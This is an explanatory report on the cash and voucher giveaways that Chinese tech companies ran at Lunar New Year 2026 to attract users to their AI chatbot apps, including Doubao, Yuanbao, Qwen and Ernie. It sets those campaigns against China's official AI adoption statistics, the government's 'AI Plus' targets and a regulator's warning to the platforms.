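# China's 2026 Lunar New Year contest for AI app users, and Doubao's 100 million daily users

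## What happened at Lunar New Year 2026?

In January and February 2026, four Chinese technology companies, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, gave away cash, vouchers and prizes to draw people to their AI chatbot apps. On 25 February, Che and Goh of Reuters reported that ByteDance's Doubao had won. It passed 100 million daily active users on 16 February, Lunar New Year's Eve, while Tencent's Yuanbao peaked at 50 million and Alibaba's Qwen at 30 million. Those figures came from AICPB.com, an independent firm that estimates app usage. Another such firm, QuestMobile, put Doubao's users at over 144 million, according to Ruwitch (2026) of the American broadcaster NPR. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba had announced budgets totaling 4.5 billion yuan, about $655 million at the exchange rate Reuters used, while ByteDance announced no total.

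### Red packets and the Spring Festival Gala

Lunar New Year is China's longest holiday, and in 2026 it officially ran for nine days from 15 February. Older relatives customarily give the young red packets, which are gifts of money in red envelopes. Friends, colleagues and bosses now exchange them too. A digital red packet is the same gift sent through a phone app, from one person's payment account to another's.

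The state broadcaster CCTV has aired the Spring Festival Gala, a live variety show of songs, dances and comedy sketches, every Lunar New Year's Eve since 1983. It lasts about four and a half hours, and families of two or three generations watch it over dinner. Chen (2026), in *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views*, put the audience on 16 February 2026 at 677 million across television and online platforms by midnight. CGTN (2026) reported that the live broadcast drew 79.29 per cent of the national television audience. CGTN belongs to the same state media group as CCTV, but even if the figures are heavily inflated, the show reaches hundreds of millions of people in one evening.

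Companies with a new consumer product want to reach this audience partly because of who is in it. Caixin Global's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) describes companies trying to reach older people and residents of smaller cities, who have been slower to take up new technology. At Lunar New Year these people have free time, and often a younger relative nearby who can install an app for them. The Asia Society, an American institution with a research centre on China, called the holiday a rare chance for the AI companies to force adoption at scale. Caixin Global's *China’s AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026) points out that the companies also gain personal data from each new user.

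### How WeChat spread mobile payment with red packets

The companies had Tencent's precedent in mind. In January 2014, Tencent added red packets to WeChat, its messaging app, which Chinese users know as Weixin. People sent 20 million of them in the first two days of that year's Lunar New Year, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat red envelopes help drive online payments use in China*.

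*Online Red Packets* (2017) describes two ways to use the feature. A sender could give money to one friend, or put money into a group chat, where the app split it at random among a limited number of people, first come, first served. If someone put 50 yuan into a group of thirty and set it for ten takers, the first ten to tap got unequal shares and the other twenty got nothing. People kept checking their phones to avoid missing out, and, according to *The red envelope war*, from the Swiss business school IMD, the thrill of winning or losing led them to send still more. The amounts hardly mattered. A government worker in Shanghai told Shi (2015), in *Tech speeds holiday cash gifts*, that some of the packets from bosses held as little as 0.01 yuan but were still great fun.

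Tencent wanted users to link their bank cards to WeChat. TechNode (2015) explained that recipients had to link at least one debit or credit card to move the money out of WeChat, or to receive a packet above a certain size. Those who did not link a card kept a balance in the app and would probably spend it there. Either outcome helped Tencent, which needed the gains because Alipay, the payment service of Alibaba's finance arm, was ten years old and had more than 300 million users.

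In 2015 Tencent brought the scheme to the gala, paying CCTV $7.7 million to sponsor the show, according to IMD. At certain moments in the broadcast, viewers who shook their phones with WeChat open had a chance to win a red packet containing a random amount of cash or a shopping coupon. The prizes that night were worth 500 million yuan, then about $83 million. According to TechNode, they came from participating businesses such as the retailer JD.com and the manufacturers Huawei and Haier. WeChat counted 11 billion shakes during the show, with a peak of 810 million in one minute at 10:34 pm. People also sent more than a billion red packets of their own on New Year's Eve.

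How many of them became payment users is harder to say. TechNode passed on a rumour that 200 million bank accounts had been linked to WeChat over the holiday, which WeChat did not confirm. Tencent's own filings are vaguer about the holiday and more useful about the trend:

- In its results for 2014, Tencent (2015) reported that more than 100 million user accounts had linked bank cards to its two payment services, Weixin Payment and Mobile QQ Wallet. It named red packets as one of the initiatives behind this.
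- In its results for the first quarter of 2015, Tencent (2015) quoted its chairman, Ma Huateng, crediting red packets with wider adoption of its payment services and a larger volume of payments.
- Monthly users of its mobile payment services then grew more than sevenfold over the year, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2015*.

By February 2016, an analyst at the bank Jefferies estimated that Weixin Pay had more than 400 million users, about the same as estimates for Alipay. Over six days of that Lunar New Year, people sent 32.1 billion red packets through WeChat, ten times as many as the year before.

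The evening of phone-shaking was only one cause of this. Tencent had also subsidised taxi rides paid for through WeChat, and it absorbed the bank charges when users sent each other money. Those charges came to more than 300 million yuan in January 2016 alone, and that March Tencent began charging users for withdrawals above a set amount. Barclays analysts quoted by the South China Morning Post thought gifts and transfers between people had driven adoption at first, followed by utility bills, shopping and local services. Red packets got people to link their bank cards, but people then needed places to use them.

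Another reason to be careful with the comparison is that red packets suited a payment service unusually well, since recipients had to start using the service to use the gift. Someone who wins cash in an AI app can withdraw it without ever asking the chatbot a question.

At Tencent's annual meeting on 26 January 2026, Ma announced a 1 billion yuan giveaway through Yuanbao and said he hoped to recreate the success of WeChat's red packets, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI Spring Festival 1 billion red envelopes!* (2026).

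### The apps at the end of 2025

Almost every claim about who was ahead rests on a count of active users. Daily active users are the different people or devices that open an app at least once in a day, and weekly and monthly active users are the same count over a week or a month. Someone who opens the app once a month adds as much to the monthly figure as someone who opens it every day, but is counted in only one week and on only one day.

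An app can have far more monthly users than daily users. If 30 million people each open an app on a single day of a 30-day month, and their visits are spread evenly, the app has 30 million monthly users and 1 million daily ones. A giveaway that rewards people for coming back each day can therefore raise the daily figure without bringing in anyone new. Companies also do not all count the same thing. Tencent, for instance, publishes monthly active "user accounts" for its messaging apps, and one person may hold several.

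Doubao went into the contest well ahead, with more weekly users at the end of 2025 than any other AI app in China. Caixin Global (2026) reported QuestMobile's figures for the week of 8 to 14 December: 155 million for Doubao, 81.6 million for DeepSeek (the app of a Chinese start-up of the same name), 20.8 million for Yuanbao and 8.7 million for Qwen.

ByteDance, which also owns the short-video app Douyin, began testing Doubao internally in June 2023 and released it two months later, well before Yuanbao appeared in May 2024, according to KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*. The same article, from around the turn of the year, cites sources who said Doubao already had more than 100 million daily users. That is hard to reconcile with AICPB's finding that Doubao's daily users quadrupled to reach that level in February.

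Tencent's main asset was WeChat, with its enormous network of friends and family groups. Yuanbao was a minor app until early 2025, when Tencent built DeepSeek's model into it. Its daily users then rose tenfold, and by September it had nearly 33 million monthly users. KrASIA cites an estimate from the ad-tracking firm AppGrowing that Tencent had spent nearly 6 billion yuan advertising Yuanbao by July, almost six times the 1 billion yuan of its holiday giveaway.

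Alibaba, the e-commerce company, entered the contest late. It renamed its AI assistant Qwen in November 2025, and the app passed 30 million monthly users within 23 days of launch. QuestMobile reported 8.7 million weekly users at about the same time. The gap shows how much the choice of measure matters, though the two figures may also come from different sources. By the time of the holiday campaigns, the Asia Society put Qwen above 100 million monthly users. Alibaba was connecting the app to its shopping, travel and payment services so that it could act as an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as ordering and paying as well as answering questions.

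Baidu owns China's dominant search engine. Its assistant, Ernie, was built into the Baidu search app, so the company could promote it to people who already had the app.

DeepSeek ran none of the four campaigns, but its growth a year earlier did much to make its rivals take the date seriously. It released its app on 11 January 2025, eighteen days before that year's Lunar New Year. The app had only about 285,000 downloads in the week of 13 to 19 January. By 9 February the total had passed 110 million, and weekly users reached 97 million at one point, according to QuestMobile data in Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch*. Daily users stood at 22.15 million on 31 January, two days into the new year, according to TrendForce's *China’s DeepSeek Hits 20M Daily Active Users, Reaching 40% of ChatGPT’s Base* (2025). The app had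 overtaken Doubao, according to AICPB data in KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January*.

The holiday does not explain all of that gain, and perhaps not most of it. Fortune (2025) reported on the eve of the new year that DeepSeek's model had matched far more expensive American ones closely enough to help knock almost $600 billion off the chipmaker Nvidia's value in a day, which made news everywhere. Other Chinese companies released new models in the same weeks without a comparable result. Still, an app that hardly anyone had heard of in mid-January passed the market leader by the end of the month, while people were at home with their phones. Most of the gain lasted, with QuestMobile's December figure of 81.6 million still more than four fifths of the peak. This gave companies with trailing apps a reason to think the ranking could change in one holiday.

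### The four campaigns

Baidu and Tencent announced their giveaways on 25 January 2026, the day before Ma spoke to Tencent's staff. Alibaba followed with a budget twice the size of theirs combined. Baidu's budget was the smallest of the three, at 500 million yuan. Without adjusting for inflation, that equalled the total handed out through WeChat during the 2015 gala.

Baidu and Tencent offered mainly cash. Alibaba paid for orders that users placed through Qwen, such as bubble tea, so users had to try the app's new shopping functions to collect the reward. ByteDance had the partnership with the gala, which the others could not buy. Caixin Global (2026) reported that ByteDance gave out 100,000 technology products during the show. Doubao's own account, in Tiger Brokers' *AI Giants Battle for Supremacy During Spring Festival*, says it also gave out cash red packets.

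The dates below come from Caixin Global. Alibaba's first round ended on 17 February, the first day of the lunar new year, and the company said that day it would extend its promotions.

| Company and app | Start and end (2026) | Announced budget | Form of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Ernie | From 26 January | 500 million yuan | Cash red packets of up to 10,000 yuan |
| Tencent, Yuanbao | 1 to 17 February | 1 billion yuan | Cash red packets of up to 10,000 yuan, through prize draws in the app |
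| Alibaba, Qwen | 6 to 17 February, then extended | 3 billion yuan | Vouchers and subsidies for orders placed through the app |
| ByteDance, Doubao | Main giveaway on 16 February, during the gala | No total announced | About 100,000 technology prizes, such as robot dogs and smart speakers, and cash red packets |

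## How widely was AI used in China, and what did the government want?

In the six months to December 2025, 602 million people in China, or 42.8 per cent of the population, used generative AI at least once. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), an official body that has surveyed internet use since 1997, published the figure in its 57th *Statistical Report on China's Internet Development* (2026). According to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), the report came out on 5 February, the day before Alibaba's campaign began.

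### What the official survey counts

One use in six months is a much looser test than any of the active-user measures. Someone who tried a chatbot once in August counts towards the 602 million, but not towards any app's daily, weekly or monthly figure for December. CNNIC also counts every kind of product together. Of the people who used generative AI, 86.0 per cent used an app, 41.4 per cent used an assistant built into a phone or other device, and 33.7 per cent used a website, with many using more than one of these. According to QuestMobile data in the same report, people used the AI companies' own apps for an average of 143.2 minutes a month, less than five minutes a day.

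CNNIC calls randomly generated landline and mobile numbers in all 31 provinces and regions of mainland China and interviews residents aged six and over. It then weights the answers to match official population statistics. For shares of internet users, it gives a maximum error of 0.64 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. A simple random sample of 23,000 people would produce roughly the same error. A telephone survey can reach people who have never installed an AI app, but it depends on people remembering what they used and recognising it as AI, which is getting harder now that search engines show AI-generated answers.

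Growth had slowed before the holiday. CNNIC's count of generative AI users rose from 249 million in December 2024 to 515 million in June 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). That gain of 266 million came in the half-year when DeepSeek became famous. The count rose by only 87 million in the next half-year.

Other surveys give much higher figures. In S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026), 89 per cent of online adults in China reported using AI tools in the last year. This figure is higher partly because S&P Global left out children and people who are offline, and asked about a whole year. But CNNIC's figures imply that only about half of online adults had used generative AI by December 2025, so leaving out those groups cannot explain the whole gap. CNNIC's number is the safer one for the share of the whole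 country.

### Who was not using AI

CNNIC publishes separate age breakdowns for AI users and internet users, which together give a rough rate of AI use for each age group. For example, people aged 60 and over made up 15.4 per cent of 1,125 million internet users, or about 173 million people. About 31 million of them, or 18 per cent, had used AI. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other groups.

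| Age | Share of internet users | Share of generative AI users | AI users per 100 internet users (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and under | 18.1% | 26.4% | 78 |
| 20–29 | 12.8% | 21.3% | 89 |
| 30–39 | 18.5% | 22.0% | 64 |
| 40–49 | 16.1% | 15.1% | 50 |
| 50–59 | 19.0% | 10.1% | 28 |
| 60 and over | 15.4% | 5.1% | 18 |

Nearly everyone in their twenties already used generative AI, so apps could gain users in this group mostly by taking them from rivals. First-time users had to come mostly from older groups. About 523 million internet users in China had not used generative AI, and nearly 300 million of them were 50 or older. The OECD (2026) found an age gap in its mostly rich member countries too. The gap between age groups was 53.6 percentage points, and only 12.5 per cent of retired and other inactive people used generative AI.

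A further 279 million people in China did not use the internet at all. About 63 million of them were under six, and more than half of the rest were 60 or older. Nearly half of the offline population aged six and over told CNNIC that they did not understand computers or the internet, and 30.2 per cent gave limited literacy as a reason, such as not knowing pinyin, the spelling system many people use to type Chinese. An app that people can talk to might help with that, as CNNIC points out, but someone has to install it first. Even among internet users, about three in ten lacked the basic skills to find, download, install and set up software, and a similar share could not link a bank card to an app and pay with it. These figures lend some support to the companies' hope that younger relatives would help at Lunar New Year.

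People with a college education made up 38.6 per cent of AI users. Another 18.8 per cent had finished senior secondary or vocational school, 29.9 per cent had a junior middle school education, and 12.7 per cent had primary schooling or less. Many of the users without a college education were still at school (students of all ages made up 30.1 per cent of users), so these figures don't show that AI had spread widely among poorly educated adults. Still, people without a college education accounted for 48 million of the 87 million users added in the second half of 2025, so growth was no longer confined to graduates.

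CNNIC does not break down AI users by province or by urban and rural areas. The closest evidence is on internet use in general. In cities and towns, 85.1 per cent of people were online, compared with 69.5 per cent in rural areas. Among those online, 57.8 per cent of urban users and 33.2 per cent of rural users were proficient in at least one of the digital skills CNNIC asked about. AI use was very probably lower in rural areas too, but how much lower is unknown.

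The companies' claims do not fill this gap. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's article on the subsidy war reports that nearly half of Qwen's AI orders came from county towns, and that 49 per cent of Yuanbao's red-packet participants were in third-tier cities, which rank well below Beijing and Shanghai commercially, or in smaller places. The two figures cannot be compared, because the first is a share of orders and the second a share of people. Neither is limited to people who were new to AI or broken down by age. The 49 per cent figure alone also doesn't show that Yuanbao's campaign did especially well in smaller places. If more than half of China's internet users live there, the campaign drew a disproportionate share of its participants from bigger cities.

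The contest had no obvious effect on the official count of AI users. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reported CNNIC's finding that China had more than 700 million users at the end of June 2026, over half the population. The total had grown by about 100 million in the half-year that included the holiday, only a little more than in the half-year before. A survey of this kind would miss people who switched apps or used AI more often, so the campaigns may have changed AI use considerably in ways it does not record.

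The June figure is also less certain than the December one. Wang (2026), in *China's Generative AI Users Pass 700 Million*, described it as an estimate. Zheng (2026), in a report with the same title, gave the shares of users who ask questions, make images, handle text and prepare work documents. All four match the December survey to the decimal point, so at least part of the newer report probably reuses older answers. A different official report, described in Ouyang (2026), *China's Generative AI Users Exceed 600 Million*, still gave "over 600 million" in November, which most likely repeats the December count and does not indicate a decline.

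### The "AI Plus" targets

The government had already set goals for AI adoption in a plan called "AI Plus", which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 26 August 2025. The name follows "Internet Plus", a policy of ten years earlier. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases AI Plus Policy*, the internet connected people to existing goods and services, so a meal ordered through an app was still the same meal, while planners expect AI to change the products and how organisations work. The plan covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation.

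The State Council (2025) wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation intelligent terminals, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Intelligent terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones and glasses. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), carried on the central government's English website, gives the 2027 goal for devices and agents but omits the Chinese word for "and the like" that leaves the original list open.

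What are these percentages of? The passage that sets the targets does not define the rate. It could mean the share of people who use such products, or of households or businesses that have them, or even of devices sold. The answer makes an enormous difference to how near China was:

- If any use of generative AI counts, the starting point was CNNIC's 42.8 per cent, and the 2027 target meant adding about 380 million people in two years.
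- If only assistants built into devices count, the same survey implies a starting point of about 18 per cent of the population.
- If only AI agents count, most use in 2025 would not qualify. The commonest purpose by far was getting questions answered, which 76.0 per cent of users did.

The 2030 target of more than 90 per cent is odd if it refers to the whole population, because only 80.1 per cent of people in China were online. To meet it, the government would first have to bring many more people online, or else count something other than people.

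Local governments adopted the same phrase but set earlier dates. The Chongqing municipal government's *Action Plan for Promoting "AI Plus"* (2025) aims for more than 70 per cent by 2026 and more than 80 per cent by 2027. The target has no settled definition, which makes it easier to bring forward and to declare met.

### Did the targets cause the holiday spending?

The state's plan was for most of the country to be using AI within two years, and six months after the plan came out, the largest internet companies were paying people to try AI apps. The red packets were in line with official policy, though the plan may not have prompted them. The state broadcaster also took ByteDance as a partner for its biggest show of the year. None of this suggests that officials disliked the promotion of AI apps as such.

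However, the evidence that the targets caused the spending is weak. The passage that sets the targets names no company and gives none a quota. The executives and others who praised the plan in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) talked about upgrading traditional industries and fostering new ones, which has little to do with consumer giveaways such as free bubble tea. Ma modeled Tencent's giveaway on WeChat's red packets, which were a commercial success. According to the Asia Society, Xi Jinping was stressing around the time of the campaigns that enterprises should drive future industries, with the government in a supporting role.

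The companies also had enough reasons to compete without a State Council document. The Asia Society described a race to become the first AI interface that people open for daily needs. The winner could earn money from what users do next and use data on their behaviour to improve its models. With growth slowing and Doubao ahead, a company that waited risked finding that the remaining potential users were already in the habit of using another app.

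The timing also suggests that companies had their own reasons to spend, since Tencent's big advertising push for Yuanbao came before the AI Plus plan. Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan had also spent 2025 competing in food delivery with heavy subsidies, which no AI target required and which regulators repeatedly told them to restrain. These companies buy market share when they think a market is about to settle. The plan probably made the holiday campaigns politically more comfortable, but they seem explainable without it.

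### The regulator's warning

On Friday 13 February 2026, during Tencent's and Alibaba's campaigns and three days before the gala, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) summoned seven platform companies. It announced the meeting the next day. *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (Cheng, 2026) lists the companies as Alibaba, ByteDance's Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's rapid-delivery service.

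SAMR told them to obey the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce, tighten their internal controls and put their promotions in order. It also warned against "cutthroat competition", which other reports translate as "excessive competition". In Chinese official usage, this means rivalry that erodes profits without producing real innovation. SAMR announced no fines.

It is unclear whether the meeting was about AI. Cheng's account of the statement mentions no AI promotion. In its *China regulatory update* (2026), the law firm CMS headed its entry on the meeting "AI 'red envelope' promotions", but wrote only that the meeting "may have been related" to them. CMS treats the connection as settled later in the same article, but the hedged wording is more trustworthy.

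The list of companies at the meeting is better evidence, though it supports two explanations. All four companies running AI campaigns attended, directly or through a subsidiary. SAMR had not called in Baidu or Tencent over food delivery in May and July 2025, so it must have had another reason to include them, and their AI giveaways are an obvious candidate. But JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale seem to have been there because of the continuing delivery dispute. Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026) treats the meeting as part of that longer dispute, and its digest notes that regulators also summoned six travel platforms that day over their lending partnerships. SAMR was most likely addressing holiday promotions in general, including the AI campaigns.

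According to Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms' Monopolistic Practices* (2026), SAMR issued antitrust guidelines on the day of the meeting that identify eight risky practices, including forced exclusivity and selling below cost. The *Antitrust Compliance Guidelines for Internet Platforms* (2026) advise companies on complying with the existing Anti-Monopoly Law. A voucher that covers the full price of a drink looks closer to selling below cost than a cash prize does, but this similarity does not establish that Alibaba broke the law.

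The *Measures for the Supervision of Online Trading Platform Rules* (2025), a separate set of rules on how trading platforms write their terms, had taken effect on 1 February. They deal more with service agreements and dispute procedures than with gifts, but they cover social networks and livestreaming services that let sellers display goods and take orders and payments. A chatbot that does the same might well come under them.

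The government could want more people to use AI and still dislike the way companies recruited them. The Asia Society noted that Beijing had begun to take falling prices more seriously, and that official commentaries were calling for a "reasonable price recovery". Paying for millions of people's drinks works against that recovery, even if it gets more people to use AI. The same tension had already appeared in food delivery, where CNNIC counted 37 million more users in 2025 while officials pressed the three main platforms to stop outbidding each other. On 1 August, the platforms issued a joint statement against destructive competition.

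After the warning, ByteDance and Tencent went ahead with their AI campaigns as planned, and Alibaba extended its promotions. On 17 April SAMR imposed penalties of 3.6 billion yuan, more than Alibaba's whole announced holiday budget, on seven e-commerce platforms for food-safety failures such as not checking the licences of shops that sold through their apps. CMS's list of enforcement actions up to the end of April includes no penalty for an AI giveaway.

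In June, before the mid-year shopping festival known as 618, Beijing's city regulator called in Taobao and Tmall, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Xiaohongshu and demanded corrections to their promotions, as Lu (2026) reported in *Beijing Watchdog Tells Alibaba, JD.Com, Other E-Commerce Giants to Fix 618 Campaign*. Alibaba and ByteDance were again involved, through their shopping businesses.

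## What did Baidu's 500 million yuan achieve?

Baidu's campaign started first and ended last, running from 26 January to 12 March 2026. It probably led many people who already had Baidu's search app to try the AI assistant inside it. But it did little for the separate Ernie app, which peaked at about 826,000 daily users, and it did not stop the search app from losing users.

### One campaign, two apps

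Baidu offers Ernie to consumers mainly through Ernie Assistant, which is built into its search app, the Baidu App, and the Ernie app, a separate download like Doubao or Qwen. Baidu gave out red packets through both, according to Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), which summarises research by the bank Morgan Stanley. The search app mattered far more. Ren (2026), in *How Many Cards Does Baidu's AI Have Left?*, treats it as Baidu's entry in the contest and notes that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all promoted standalone AI apps.

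Li (2026), in *A 3 Billion Yuan Treat vs a Social Party*, reported that Baidu tied its red packets closely to AI functions such as searching with a photo and making videos. People had to use the AI to earn the money, but someone who makes one video for a prize may never make another.

Very few people can have won the maximum prize of 10,000 yuan, since 50,000 such prizes would have used up the whole 500 million yuan. The Baidu App had more than 700 million monthly users, so an equal split would have given each of them about 0.70 yuan.

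Li describes Baidu's aim as defensive. The company wanted to move its search users to AI functions and keep them from leaving. The holiday suited this because people search for seasonal things anyway. Gu (2026) reports in *Baidu Stakes Out the AI Gateway* that someone who searched for New Year's Eve recipes or polite greetings got an answer written by the assistant, without downloading anything. The assistant could also phone older relatives to pass on good wishes.

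Baidu also became chief AI partner of the gala on Beijing Satellite TV, the capital's broadcaster. This was a step down from 2019, when Baidu was the exclusive red packet partner of the CCTV gala. The South China Morning Post's *Baidu seeks to play catch up in mobile app race* described the 2019 deal as an attempt to bring more people to the search app and catch up with Tencent and Alibaba. By 2026 ByteDance had the partnership with CCTV, and Baidu was using red packets to promote a new product to people who already had the search app.

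### Did Ernie's users really quadruple?

On 10 February, about two weeks into the campaign, Baidu announced that the assistant's monthly users had quadrupled. It also said people were generating 50 times as many images and 40 times as many videos, and that use of the phone-call function had grown nearly fourfold.

Baidu must have meant that its assistant's monthly users quadrupled over a year. Gu's Chinese report makes the comparison with the same period a year earlier, but the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's article on the subsidy war gives the start of the campaign as the baseline. The assistant already had more than 200 million monthly users in December 2025, according to AlphaSense's *Baidu Inc Earnings*, a digest of the company's results. Four times that is over 800 million, which is more than the number of people who used the Baidu App and well above the 602 million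 people whom CNNIC counted as users of any generative AI in the second half of 2025.

That makes the claim believable, but much weaker evidence of what the campaign achieved. Ren cites QuestMobile's estimate that the assistant had 360 million monthly users in the first quarter of 2026. If that was four times the figure a year earlier, the assistant had about 90 million users then. It gained at least 110 million more by December, before Baidu had given out any red packets, and up to another 160 million by the first quarter. This arithmetic is rough because it mixes Baidu's own count with QuestMobile's, but it suggests that a large part of the year's growth came before the campaign.

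The red packets may not explain all of the rest, either. Baidu released a new model, Ernie 5.0, in January, and several long-standing users told Ren that it was good at everyday office work such as writing and organising material. Some people would also have come across the assistant while searching for recipes, even if Baidu had not been paying them.

The claims about images and videos are even harder to interpret because they give multiples without starting figures. A 50-fold rise could be from 20,000 images a day to 1 million, or from 2 million to 100 million. Baidu was also rewarding people for using the video function it was measuring. Two weeks of use during a giveaway cannot establish Gu's claim that the growth marked a move from festive novelty to frequent, practical use.

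### How the separate app could be so small

QuestMobile's figures for the separate Ernie app, as relayed by Morgan Stanley, seem to describe a different product:

- Weekly users peaked at 3.4 million in the week of 9 to 15 February, compared with an average of 2.2 million since the start of the year. They fell by 27 per cent the following week.
- Daily users peaked at 826,000, compared with an average of 627,000, and then fell by 18 per cent.

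At its peak, Ernie had gained about 200,000 daily users. Doubao's peak was about 175 times as high as Ernie's, according to QuestMobile's figures. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026) also reported that Ernie's downloads boomed briefly and its ranking fell quickly after the holiday.

These figures are compatible with Baidu's claims because they cover different groups of users. Suppose a woman opens the Baidu App on New Year's Eve, searches for a dumpling recipe and asks the assistant a follow-up question. She counts as a user of the Baidu App and of Ernie Assistant, but not of the Ernie app. Her nephew, who downloads the Ernie app to collect a red packet, does count as a user of that app. If people like her outnumber people like him by a hundred to one, Ernie Assistant can have a huge number of users while the Ernie app has very few.

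QuestMobile itself gives figures for both, so this is not a case of a company contradicting an independent tracker.

| Users counted | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Assistant, monthly | December 2025 | More than 200 million | Baidu's results, in AlphaSense |
| Ernie Assistant, monthly | First quarter of 2026 | 360 million | QuestMobile, in Ren |
| Separate Ernie app, weekly | 9 to 15 February 2026 | 3.4 million | QuestMobile, in Wallstreetcn |
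| Separate Ernie app, daily | Peak during the campaign | 826,000 | QuestMobile, in Wallstreetcn |

Morgan Stanley concluded that Baidu was almost absent from the contest. That is fair if only standalone apps count, but such a comparison leaves out nearly everyone who used Ernie. Taken at face value, Ernie's 360 million monthly users would put it slightly ahead of Doubao, which had 345 million in March according to QuestMobile data in *Baidu at a Crossroads*, an article in China Entrepreneur magazine.

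That number doesn't make Ernie China's leading AI product. People who open Doubao have chosen to use a chatbot, while people who search on Baidu may get an answer from Ernie without asking for one. It is unclear how much a person has to do before Baidu or QuestMobile counts that as use. If reading an AI-written answer is enough, Baidu can raise the number by showing such answers for more searches.

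Baidu's own growth figures suggest that many people used the assistant only occasionally. Monthly users quadrupled in the year to February, but daily users did not quite double in the year to March. If both rates had applied to the same month, the average user would have used the assistant on about half as many days as a year earlier. Some of the gap may instead come from people who stopped using it after the holiday.

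Building an assistant into a popular app does have advantages. It lets the many internet users who cannot install software themselves use Ernie, and it protects Baidu's main business. A person in the industry told Ren that a successful standalone Ernie might have drawn people away from Baidu's search engine, so building it in was the company's best option. But one Baidu employee joked that Ernie had ended up as a plug-in for search.

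But the assistant depends on people opening the search app, and fewer of them were doing so. QuestMobile found that the Baidu App's daily and weekly users fell week by week from the start of 2026, despite the promotion. Baidu's own monthly counts also fell, from 708 million users in September 2025 to 655 million in March 2026 and 604 million in September 2026. The app lost 53 million users in the half-year that included the campaign and 51 million in the next. These figures show no sign that the red packets slowed the decline, though the app might have lost more users without them.

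### What Baidu reported afterwards

In its first-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reported 655 million monthly users for its search app but gave no number for Ernie Assistant. Its chief executive, Robin Li, gave growth rates instead on the call with analysts (transcript in MarketBeat, *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report*, 2026). Li said the assistant had nearly twice as many daily users in March as a year earlier and more than three times as many rounds of conversation, so the average daily user was talking to it considerably more. He also said that more people were coming back the day after using it, but not how many.

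These are better signs than a monthly count during a giveaway, though the campaign was still running for the first twelve days of March. The June figure is more useful because it shows growth months after the campaign ended. Daily users were then 83 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Caijing's *Baidu's Ernie Assistant Launches Task Engine 2.0* (2026), which the site labels as company publicity. A year-on-year comparison can't show how much of that growth came from the campaign, and without the number of users, it can't be compared with Doubao's or Qwen's.

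By November, attention had moved to the search app's loss of users. China Business Herald's *Baidu's New AI Businesses Top Half of Core Revenue for Third Straight Quarter* (2026) reported that the app had fallen to 604 million users and that advertising revenue had dropped 22 per cent, but gave no figure for Ernie's users.

The separate app did not recover. By March it had dropped out of QuestMobile's ten largest AI apps, and Ren put it below 5 million monthly users in June, when Doubao had 382 million. The product may have been part of the reason. Users complained that Ernie 5.1, released in May, had become "stupider", even though Baidu was advertising that it ranked first among Chinese models on a public ranking of text ability. Some also objected to advertising in the answers. One user who asked how compensation works for someone hit by a vehicle found a law firm's contact details at the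 end of the reply.

### One assistant in place of many

Baidu had also made its AI hard to recognise. It had changed the chatbot's Chinese name from Wenxin Yiyan to Wenxiaoyan, while its search division released several similar tools with names such as Baidu AI Assistant and Baidu AI Search. An employee told Ren that even she could not keep track of them all. The confusion was a serious handicap for a company trying to form a new habit in 46 days, because people who liked one of the tools might not know what to look for afterwards.

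In June Baidu merged the web versions of the Ernie chatbot and app into Ernie Assistant's, leaving consumers with a single AI assistant site. It also connected the assistant more closely to search. Luo Rong, who runs the search business, told analysts in August that a single search answer could now lead into a longer conversation, according to ITHome's *Baidu 2026 Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). On the same call, management said it was confident it could return Ernie to the first tier of AI models. Baidu had recently hired Sun Tianxiang, a specialist in large models, to lead the research behind Ernie.

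Two days later Baidu announced an upgrade that lets the assistant carry out longer tasks. A user can ask for a report, for example, and the assistant gathers and processes the material and delivers a finished document, either at once or at a set time. Baidu charges nothing for this, while many competing products require subscriptions or credits. Baidu also introduced interactive search results. Someone who looks up how a concave lens forms an image can move the object on the screen and watch the image change.

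Baidu has not fully consolidated its AI products into one, however. In March it launched DuMate, another agent for everyday work, which runs on computers and phones and also completes long tasks by itself. In July, a month after tidying up its websites, Baidu promoted DuMate more than any other product at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. An employee told Ren that by then most of the company's attention to AI had shifted to business customers.

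## How did Tencent give away one billion yuan through Yuanbao?

On 26 January 2026, Tencent's chairman, Ma Huateng (Pony Ma), told staff he hoped Yuanbao's cash giveaway would repeat the success of WeChat's red packets. The campaign ran from 1 to 17 February, and Tencent reported more than 3.6 billion prize draws and over 50 million daily users. People shared the offer so heavily on WeChat, which Tencent also owns, that WeChat blocked the links on the fourth day.

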